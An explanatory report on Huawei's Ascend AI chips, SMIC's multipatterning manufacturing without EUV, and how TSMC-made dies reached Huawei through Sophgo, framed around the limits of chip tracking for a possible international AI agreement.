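# China's domestic AI chip production and the limits of supply-chain tracking: Huawei Ascend and SMIC

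## What are Ascend chips, and why would an AI agreement track chips?

Ascend is Huawei's brand of AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. Huawei, a Chinese company that also makes telecoms equipment and smartphones, designs the chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to other firms. Its main manufacturer is now SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading maker of chips designed by other companies. Before 2020 it was TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), and TSMC-made parts kept reaching Huawei after US rules banned such supply.

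Who made which part matters outside the chip trade because some proposed international AI agreements depend on knowing how many AI chips exist and where they are. China's domestic production is a hard case for those agreements.

### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon or the finished device that goes into a server. For counting purposes, an AI chip is the finished device, a package that holds one or more logic dies together with memory.

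The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of it on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cuts them apart. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of the size Huawei used in its Ascend 910B. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect. If fatal defects land at random with density D, a die of area A has none with probability e^(−DA). With an average of one fatal defect per five square centimetres, about 45% of 400 mm² dies would have none, compared with 26% of 665 mm² dies.

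A large model's parameters take up many gigabytes, and a chip's arithmetic units sit idle when data reach them too slowly. Most leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies connected to the logic die by thousands of fine wires. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense, so manufacturers mount the logic dies and the HBM side by side on a shared base called an interposer, which is usually a slab of silicon with copper wiring and no transistors. This step is called advanced packaging.

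Packaging also lets designers put more computing power in a chip than a single die can provide. The research group Epoch AI, in a comparison of Huawei with the American chip designer Nvidia, puts the largest possible logic die at about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power place several dies side by side in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM, and Huawei's 910C also has two logic dies. The number of chips made from a given number of dies therefore depends on how they are packaged. A million dies of the 910B's type could become a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs.

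### Who makes what

Few companies do all of this themselves. Huawei and Nvidia design chips. Foundries manufacture chips to other firms' designs, and the largest, TSMC, makes Nvidia's processors. HBM comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce it in quantity. A packager then assembles the pieces. TSMC also does this for Nvidia, while Huawei depends on other firms.

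Foundries sort their manufacturing technology into generations called process nodes, which they label in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. The label no longer measures any one feature of the chip and is best read as a product name. SMIC uses its own names, such as N+1 and N+3. These names are all used loosely. For example, Epoch AI calls N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, a 7 nm node in one passage and a 5–7 nm equivalent in another.

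Transistor density is a better basis for comparison. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million.

Much of that difference comes from lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. For its most advanced nodes, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm, and print its finest patterns in several passes, a technique called multipatterning.

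### The Ascend generations

The original Ascend 910 was an ordinary product of the international chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes a 456 mm² logic die that TSMC made on its N7+ process, using EUV for a few layers, in a package with four stacks of HBM and a separate input/output die.

The United States ended that arrangement in two steps. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of organisations that sellers may not send controlled goods to without a licence. In 2020 it barred Huawei from obtaining semiconductors made with American technology or software, a rule broad enough to cover chips from a Taiwanese fab. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei (Lim, 2024, *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’*).

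Huawei's next AI chip, the 910B, had a redesigned and much larger logic die of about 665 mm². The 910C, its most capable chip in 2025, has two dies of that size in one package. Huawei went back to smaller dies for its current generation, the Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but Huawei has to rely far more on SMIC for the 950. SMIC's process is less mature, which makes large dies expensive to produce.

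The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, when a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic, so the chip can use slower memory, probably similar to the low-power type common in phones. The 950DT is for training and for decode, when a model generates its answer piece by piece, rereading its parameters for each piece. This work needs HBM, which Huawei has trouble getting. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the 950 family is the first to use memory that Huawei designed itself, though the company has given few details about how the memory is made.

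The first computing cluster built on the Ascend 950DT began operating in mid-November 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

Huawei has brought forward the launch of the Ascend 960. In April 2026, slides from Huawei (2026) still showed the chip arriving in the fourth quarter of 2027. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced a 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is now due nine months earlier and the 960PR three months earlier, according to Cooter's *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (2026). The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Huawei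 gave the memory figures below for the 960 and 970 in September 2025, before it split the 960 into two versions, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists them.

| Chip | Date | Logic dies | Foundry | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | Before the 2020 cut-off | One, 456 mm² | TSMC, openly | Four HBM stacks |
| 910B | After the cut-off | One, about 665 mm² | TSMC (through another firm) and SMIC | HBM |
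| 910C | 2025 | Two, about 665 mm² each | TSMC (through another firm) and SMIC | 128 GB HBM, 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | Two, about 400 mm² each | Mainly SMIC | 128 GB, probably not HBM, 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | Two, about 400 mm² each | Mainly SMIC | Up to 144 GB HBM, 4 TB/s |
| 960DT, 960PR | Q1 and Q3 2027 (planned) | Not public | SMIC (expected) | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s (2025 plan) |
| 970 | 2028 (planned) | Not public | SMIC (expected) | 288 GB, 14.4 TB/s (2025 plan) |
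| 980 | 2029 (planned) | Not public | Not public | Not public |

A chip's launch date is a poor guide to how many units customers can get. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were in short supply.

Ascend chips differ in performance from one another and from Nvidia's chips. At the 8-bit precision common in AI work, Huawei's Ascend 950DT is rated at one petaflop (a million billion operations a second), about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit precision. Analysts therefore often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same rated speed. The conversion probably overstates the Ascend's practical performance, because it leaves out memory and software, and Huawei's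 software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Huawei makes up for the lower computing power of each Ascend chip by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the newer Atlas 950 design links up to 8,192. This should, if anything, make large Chinese computing sites easier to find, because matching the computing power of Nvidia chips takes more Ascends, and the extra chips need floor space and electricity.

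### Why an agreement would follow chips

An international agreement on AI might cap the size of training runs, or have its members pause work on the most capable models. Political support for one is uncertain. In September 2026, leaders of the AI industry were calling for slower development on safety grounds, and ABC News reported that President Trump played down the call and insisted that the United States keep its lead over China. If governments did sign an agreement, each would want a way to check on the others. Software offers little to check, because a trained model is a set of files that anyone who holds them can copy and send abroad without leaving much trace.

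Chips are physical objects, and developers need them in large numbers. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Running models for the public can take more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. A government that knew where all such chips were would know roughly who could train what. In China, it would have to track Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's, because the country's leading laboratories still train largely on Nvidia hardware and use domestic chips more for running finished models, according to The Straits Times.

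A final reason to track chips is that few companies can make them. One firm sells EUV machines, one foundry makes Nvidia's processors, and three companies supply most of the HBM. An inspectorate might be able to monitor a handful of fabs and track the chips that leave them, but it could not monitor every data centre in the world from the outside.

Supply-chain tracking works much like stock-keeping. The count starts at the fab, where the number of wafers processed, multiplied by the dies per wafer and the yield, gives the number of working logic dies. Packaging records show how many chips those dies went into. Sales records show which server makers and data centres received the chips, and inspectors can visit the data centres to check that they are there. If 100,000 good dies leave a fab and the packagers can account for only 90,000, someone has to explain the other 10,000. Each figure comes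 from a company's records, so the method depends on companies keeping honest records and being willing to show them.

Such a count can miss a chip when the foundry records the die under the name of a customer that is secretly buying for someone else. This happened at TSMC, which made many of the dies in the 910B and 910C on another firm's order. The dies' origin was not obvious from the finished product, either. Working from published photographs of the 910B's die, Tom's Hardware repeated the common belief that SMIC had made it, and thought its large size probably reflected SMIC's lower transistor density. A count can also miss a chip made entirely by Chinese firms. If SMIC makes the logic die, CXMT supplies the memory and a Chinese firm packages the two for Huawei, no foreign seller has a record of the chip. Designing and making chips within one country is called indigenous production. Huawei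 has not fully reached it, since some of its chips still contain foreign memory and SMIC still runs on foreign machines, but each Ascend generation since the 910C has moved closer.

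## How does SMIC make advanced chips with older lithography machines?

Multipatterning is slow and expensive, but SMIC has used it to develop a process slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV machines for several layers. Monitoring only the fabs with EUV machines under an AI agreement would therefore miss every Ascend die that SMIC makes.

### The limit of one exposure

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects a shrunken image of the mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Engineers measure how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of a line. The smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print follows from the Rayleigh formula, which ASML uses to describe its own machines:

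half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can gather. The coefficient k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the resist and the angle of the illumination.

Better engineering can lower k1, but not below 0.25. The lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and finer lines spread the beams at wider angles. The lens must collect at least two of these beams to reproduce the lines. Two beams that meet at the widest angle the lens allows produce stripes with a pitch of λ / (2 × NA). The half-pitch is then λ / (4 × NA), which is the Rayleigh formula with k1 at 0.25.

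SMIC's DUV machines reach a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35 because a film of water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer. Semiconductor Digest gives 1.35 as the maximum with water. With 193 nm light and a realistic k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so the pitch is about 80 nm. Even with k1 at its physical limit of 0.25, the pitch would be about 71 nm. The NA of ASML's highest-resolution DUV machines has not increased since 2008. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) describes an ASML machine with an NA of 1.35 and a resolution of 38 nm, and ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives the same NA for the company's current machines.

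The optics of standard EUV machines gather less light, with an NA of 0.33, but the machines can print finer features because their light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm. At the same k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is about 11.5 nm.

The tightest wires in SMIC's current chips have a pitch of 32.5 nm. Printing them in one exposure would require a k1 of 0.40 on an EUV machine, which is well above the minimum possible, but 0.11 on a DUV machine, which no lens or resist can achieve.

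### Dividing the pitch

The simplest way around the limit is to split the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the remaining lines in the gaps. Two patterns with a pitch of 80 nm make one with a pitch of 40 nm, and three make one of about 27 nm. The patterns must be aligned precisely, because if the second lands 3 nm to the left, every other gap is 3 nm too narrow and the rest are 3 nm too wide. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* explains that fabs still use this method for cuts and for the small holes that connect wiring layers. For dense parallel lines, they prefer a method that places the lines without a second exposure.

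That method is self-aligned double patterning (SADP), and it has four steps:

1. **Line.** The fab prints lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm and etches them into a sacrificial layer. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. **Spacer.** It coats everything with a thin, even film and then etches straight down. The etch clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the sides of the mandrels.
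3. **Removal.** A second etch attacks the mandrels and spares the film. Where each mandrel stood, two thin walls remain.
4. **Transfer.** The walls act as a stencil for etching the pattern into the layer below.

Each mandrel has two sides, so the number of lines doubles and the pitch falls from 80 nm to 40 nm. The walls' position depends on the mandrels and the thickness of the film, which fabs can control far more precisely than the placement of a second exposure.

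Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer cycle twice, using the narrow lines from the first round as mandrels for the second. This reduces an 80 nm pitch to 40 nm and then to 20 nm. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes an experiment that started with a DUV pattern of 40 nm lines and 50 nm spaces, a pitch of 90 nm. Engineers grew silicon dioxide spacers on the pattern, removed the mandrels with an oxygen plasma, grew a second set of spacers and removed the second mandrels with a chlorine plasma. They then etched the pattern into silicon at a pitch of 22.5 nm, a quarter of the original.

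The spacer film wraps all the way around a mandrel, so each pair of walls is joined at the ends in a closed loop. To turn these lines into wires, the fab has to cut the loops apart, and Chen notes in *SAQP cost reduction* that each cutting step can need its own mask.

### What laboratories found in Huawei's phones

SMIC has published little about its advanced processes. Most of what outsiders know comes from laboratories that buy Huawei phones and cut open the Kirin processors inside. These chips are much smaller than Ascend dies, but SMIC makes both on the same family of processes. The Ascend 950 and the Kirin 9030, for example, both use N+3.

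SMIC was shipping chips made on N+1, its first 7 nm-class process, by 2022, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). It made them with DUV lithography alone, as TSMC had done with its first 7 nm process. TSMC introduced EUV in a later version, N7+. Huawei was the only customer for N7+ and used it for the original Ascend 910. SMIC has had to continue with DUV since TSMC moved to EUV.

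Huawei returned to making its own flagship phone processors in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on its N+2 process. TSMC had made its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, on a 5 nm process, so Huawei had to design for a less dense process than it had used three years earlier. The part of the chip that runs AI models went from two large cores and a small one to one of each, probably to save space, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei stayed on N+2 for the next two Kirin processors.

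In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Kirin 9030 and identified a new SMIC process, N+3 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements in June 2026. Their laboratory sliced the chip in two perpendicular directions and photographed the slices with an electron microscope, then did the same to a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6. The table gives their main measurements in nanometres. The N+2 pitches are calculated from the percentage changes they report. M0 is the wiring layer closest to the transistors, and M1 to M3 lie above it.

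| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch (ridges that form the transistors) | – | about 32 | 34 |
| Gate pitch (spacing of transistor gates) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | about 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Cell height (the standard building block of a circuit) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 (calculated) | 113.4 | 107.7 |

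The pitches in the Kirin 9030 are consistent with the Rayleigh formula. The higher M4 to M6 layers have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, which is about the limit for a single exposure. M2 has a pitch of 40 nm, half of 80 nm, which fits double patterning. M1, at 38 nm, would need a starting pitch of 76 nm, the finest that the ASML machine of 2008 could print. M0 is too fine for double patterning, and Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC used quadruple patterning there, which implies a starting pitch of 130 nm. They also trace the fins back to a printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nm. A DUV machine can print both of these starting patterns without difficulty, but the depositions and etches that follow are hard.

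Finer wires account for only part of N+3's density. SMIC also changed the layout of its circuits to suit the process, an approach called design-technology co-optimisation. Each transistor has two fins, compared with three or four in early designs of this type. The electrical contact to the gate sits directly above the working part of the transistor instead of to one side, which makes the cell shorter. Neighbouring cells are separated by a single isolating gap instead of the double gap used in older designs. TSMC's N6 also uses two fins and a single gap, but it doesn't place the gate contact above the working part of the transistor.

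The density figures are a weighted average of two common circuit elements, a simple logic gate (60%) and a storage element (40%). In practice, they depend on the area of a cell, which is its height multiplied by the gate pitch. This area shrank by 18% from N+2 to N+3, and the table's figure of about 93 million for N+2 is calculated from that change.

Huawei used the extra density to add more circuitry. The Kirin 9030 is almost the same size as the Kirin 9020, at about 140 mm², but has one more processor core, six graphics units instead of four, and larger caches.

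According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, at the government's direction. So inspectors who knew SMIC's fabs well could still miss production elsewhere.

### The price of doing without EUV

An EUV machine could print a layer of lines in one exposure, but quadruple patterning takes many more steps. Semiconductor Digest describes a version, presented by Sophie Thibaut of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, that uses one exposure, two spacer depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches. Cutting the lines adds further steps. A layer that needs one exposure for its lines and two for its cuts occupies a lithography machine for about three times as long as a layer that needs only one exposure, so the same machines finish fewer wafers a month.

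Small errors also pass from one round to the next. If the mandrels come out 2 nm too wide, the walls on either side of each mandrel stand 2 nm too far apart, and the walls of neighbouring mandrels stand 2 nm too close together. This error, called pitch walking, makes later etches uneven and can slow a chip down or waste power. For pitches of 18 to 24 nm, Semiconductor Digest reports target line widths of 7 nm that may vary by only 0.5 nm. The Kirin 9030 seems to show some of this variation, as its narrow M0 wires alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm. Ahmad and Wagner take the pattern as a sign of quadruple patterning. They also found that the trenches for these wires narrow towards the bottom more than those in M1 and M2, partly by design and partly because the pitch is so tight.

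More steps also mean more chances to ruin a die. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" for N+3, mainly because of its tight metal pitch, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. He based that forecast on the chip's structure, since a teardown of a working die can't show how many others failed. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) described SMIC's yields on its 7 nm-class processes as poor, especially for dies as large as the Ascend's.

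Multipatterning also limits chip designers, because spacers naturally produce straight, parallel lines, which suit transistor fins and memory arrays better than irregular wiring. TSMC's N6 offers a compact set of standard cells and a faster one, which designers can mix on a die, but Ahmad and Wagner found only one set in the Kirin 9030. They think SMIC's smaller customer base and China's more limited design software are the likely reasons, so multipatterning may not be the cause of this difference.

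The cost of multipatterning doesn't set a hard limit on what SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues judge that one of ASML's older DUV models, the NXT:1980, can make 7 nm-class logic and probably finer, if someone is willing to ignore or subsidise the slow output and low yield. A government that regards AI chips as strategic may well do so, so the cost is a weak basis for predicting when China will stop.

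### Is N+3 a 5 nm process or a 7 nm process?

Accounts of N+3 differ on whether it is a 7 nm or 5 nm-class process, sometimes within the same company. TechInsights' first analysis called it a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, the company's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* used both the 7 nm and 5 nm labels across its headline and summary.

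Judged by density, SMIC's N+3 process is closest to 6 nm. It is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6. Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's 5 nm process at roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which makes N+3 about 18% less dense than that process.

Analysts also disagree somewhat about where SMIC made its gains. TechInsights saw little improvement in the fin and gate pitches, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, whereas Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch 9.5% smaller than before. Both analyses found considerably tighter wiring, and M0 shrank twice as much as the gate pitch.

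The M0 pitch of SMIC's N+3 process is 32.5 nm, smaller than the 36 nm in a current Intel processor made on 18A, Intel's most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their title but called it cherry-picked. M0 only connects transistors within a cell, and Intel can use a looser pitch there because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer. By their count, N+3 is 38% less dense than the compact version of 18A. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* reaches the same conclusion and adds that 18A uses a newer type of transistor.

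Density is also a poor guide to energy use. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 and draws 1 watt, while the Kirin core draws 4.5 watts. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, and part from Apple's access to newer TSMC processes. For AI chips, the relevant comparison is TSMC's N3P, which is about twice as dense as N+3.

### How far can DUV go?

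Quadruple patterning could in principle go well below SMIC's 32.5 nm pitch. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, by chentfred, puts the limit at 19 nm, assuming that the finest pitch for a single exposure is 76 nm. The practical problem is how many layers would need quadruple patterning.

Ahmad and Wagner worked out what SMIC's next process, N+4, might look like. To shorten the cell from 228 nm to 198 nm, SMIC would have to reduce the number of M0 wires between the power lines from five to four and bring the two types of transistor in each cell closer together. The M2 pitch would tighten to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning. M1 would probably require it too, unless SMIC accepted a much looser pitch and less freedom in routing wires. The gate pitch could fall to 54 nm, close to what Intel once reached without EUV. These changes would give about 138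 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly TSMC's 5 nm density. Epoch AI uses almost the same figure, 137 million, and expects the process to appear in the Ascend 970 in 2028.

The same paper's estimate for N+5 assumes that SMIC moves power delivery and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. That would free space on the front and allow a density of about 164 million transistors per square millimeter. SMIC would have to thin wafers, align patterns on both sides and build new metal layers on the back, none of which appears in its current chips. These are estimates of what the technology could allow, and SMIC has not announced either design.

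Meanwhile, TSMC aims to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class process by 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to have about twice the density of SMIC's throughout.

### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Huawei's approach is to stack circuits vertically. In May 2026, He Tingbo, who runs its semiconductor business, proposed that chip designers aim to cut the time signals take to travel, rather than only shrink transistors (Huawei (2026)). The main technique, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, splits a block of circuitry between two dies and bonds them face to face, copper pad to copper pad. A signal can then take a short vertical path instead of crossing the die along a long wire. Shorter wires also need fewer amplifying circuits, which saves power.

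Huawei launched the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. Huawei claims that it fits 55% more transistors per square millimetre without a new process node, and that different parts of the chip use 41% to 66% less power (Li, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, 2026). Die photographs in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show two dies of about 121 mm² each, one with most of the computing logic and the other with mainly memory. A second teardown, described in Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, attributes the upper die to N+3 and the lower one to N+2, though neither company has confirmed this. The teardown found about 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die, which take up about 8% of its usable area.

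Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic the chip stacks, because the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuitry. AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a bonded die. Huawei's version is more ambitious, since Bùi reports that each major block spans both dies, with the execution units on top and their caches directly underneath. However, the logic itself is not spread evenly over the two layers.

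Huawei's density figure for the Kirin 9050 Pro counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. By this count, density rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million. Counting the area of both dies brings the new figure down to 119 million, less than in the older chip. (Huawei's 155 million is well above the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner give for N+3, so figures from the two methods should not be mixed.) The two dies together also have about 70% more area than the single die of the Kirin 9030, so LogicFolding saves space in a phone but does not save wafers.

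Huawei plans to start stacking dies in its Ascend chips with the Ascend 990, around 2030, according to TrendForce. AI chips are harder to stack than phone processors, partly because they produce more heat. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. AI chips also use larger dies, which are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies worked, about half of all two-die stacks would too, but at the same defect density only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. This assumes that the manufacturer doesn't test dies before bonding them. Testing first and bonding only good dies would avoid much of the loss, but the yield of the large dies themselves would still be low.

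Huawei's published plan is to raise transistor density gradually to 292 million per square millimetre of footprint by 2030, then jump to 400 million in 2031, which it equates with a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner think the jump implies either a third layer, some use of EUV, or much more aggressive DUV patterning. Other companies can also stack layers, and theirs are denser to begin with. Nvidia's Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates Feynman's density at more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times what it expects of an unstacked Ascend on N+4.

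## How did chips made by TSMC get into Huawei's Ascend 910B?

While SMIC was still improving its 7 nm-class processes, Huawei also got logic dies made by TSMC. Anonymous sources told reporters that TSMC made them for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which had ordered a die that matched the one in Huawei's chip. TSMC has since acknowledged making the dies, without naming the customer. How they reached Huawei is still unclear. Sophgo denies any dealings with Huawei, and no public order or shipping record shows the transfer.

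### A chip credited to SMIC

TSMC stopped all shipments to Huawei after 15 September 2020, and the Ascend 910B appeared later. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, traced the chip to server products as early as 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Huawei held no launch event for the chip, which became better known in 2023, when the Chinese AI company iFlytek unveiled a server that used it and the search company Baidu ordered more than 1,000.

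US rules barred TSMC from making chips like the Ascend 910B for Huawei, so many observers assumed that SMIC had made it. Photographs of the die seemed to support this assumption. Tom's Hardware noted that the 910B had fewer cores than the original 910, despite its larger die. A less dense manufacturing process would explain that, but so would a designer's decision to use the space differently. Photographs taken from above show a chip's layout, but usually not in enough detail to identify the process.

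Even the reports that credited SMIC with the 910B disagreed about which process it had used. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* cited earlier reports that it was SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* named the first generation, N+1, and still maintained that the 910B had nothing to do with TSMC. Tsai and Li write in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that the Financial Times also attributed the 910C to SMIC, using its N+2 process.

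These reports were partly right, since SMIC also made Ascend dies. But they missed TSMC's dies, which probably outnumbered SMIC's in the chips Huawei shipped in 2024.

### The discovery in October 2024

The first evidence came from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that took apart a 910B and found a logic die made by TSMC. Bloomberg broke the news on 22 October 2024, citing unnamed people who knew about the teardown. TechInsights had not published its report and declined to comment.

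TSMC had already acted by then. An anonymous Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei (*TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, Fortune, 2024). TSMC stopped shipments to the customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities, the official said. A Reuters source quoted in The Edge Malaysia (2024) said TSMC notified the United States after learning of TechInsights' finding. If that is right, TSMC had not caught the problem through its own checks on its customers.

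Taiwan's economic ministry confirmed parts of this account on the record. It said TSMC had reported the incident without naming the customer. The ministry described the customer as "an old client" that had been buying from TSMC since before the 2020 deadline, and said shipments had stopped on 11 October.

The customer's name, Xiamen Sophgo, became public on the weekend of 26 and 27 October. The technology news site The Information reported that TSMC and the US Commerce Department had found similarities between Huawei's AI chips and the chips TSMC made for Sophgo, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain, Co-Founder Deny Involvement in Reported US Probe on Huawei* (2024). Two people told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B. "Similar" could mean a related design and "matching" the very same product, and no public document settles which it was.

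Sophgo is a chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a large Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. Micree Zhan co-founded both companies, according to a corporate registration database that Reuters consulted. Sophgo's website lists research centres in more than ten cities. An order from Sophgo would have looked more ordinary than one from an unknown firm.

In 2021, however, prosecutors in New Taipei raided Bitmain's operations in Taiwan and accused two affiliates of illegally recruiting semiconductor engineers. Four defendants pleaded guilty and paid fines. The case gave TSMC a reason to look closely at companies connected with Bitmain, although it had nothing to do with Huawei.

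### What the companies said

TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo all issued denials, but TSMC's and Huawei's could be true even if Sophgo passed the dies on. TSMC said that it "has not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020", which is correct if it sold only to Sophgo. Huawei said it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the United States changed its rules in 2020, which may not cover dies that another company ordered. Huawei also told Bloomberg that it "has never launched the 910B chip", although customers had been buying it for at least a year.

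In a statement quoted by Sun (2024), Sophgo said it had never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove this. If the statement is true, either Sophgo's dies reached Huawei without its knowledge or the reports linking the die to Sophgo's order are wrong.

In October 2024 there was also a possible innocent explanation, that the 910B's dies came from TSMC chips Huawei had stockpiled before the 2020 cut-off. Huawei was still using that stockpile years later. heise online's *Surprise* gave the example of a Huawei laptop, unveiled at the end of 2023, with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020.

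TSMC's later statements make this very unlikely. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC disclosed that it had told the authorities that one type of chip it made for a customer might have gone to a restricted company or into that company's product. A year after the discovery, TSMC told Bloomberg that "shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then". TSMC could have halted production only if it was still making the die in 2024, four years after it stopped supplying Huawei.

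### How a teardown identifies the foundry

A laboratory starts by opening the package and separating the logic die from the memory. Some dies carry a part number in one of their metal layers, and TechInsights lists the processor in the original Ascend 910 as Hi1980. Such markings can identify the designer, but they are weak evidence of who made the die, because a designer who wants to hide its origin can change them or leave them out.

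The next clue is the layout, which the laboratory photographs from above. It shows how many cores the die has, where its memory sits and which connections run to the HBM. This helps match the die to a product or another die, but does not identify the foundry, because the designer decides most of the layout.

To identify the foundry, the laboratory has to measure much smaller structures. As Ahmad and Wagner did with the Kirin 9030, it photographs cross-sections of the die to see the shape of the transistors and the spacing and thickness of each wiring layer. It can also strip the layers away one by one to measure the standard cells from above. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* lists the process node, the stack of metal layers and the memory bit cells among its findings. A bit cell is the small circuit that stores one bit, and a die repeats it millions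 of times. Foundries normally supply these cells ready-made, so their size and shape are a good sign of which foundry made the die.

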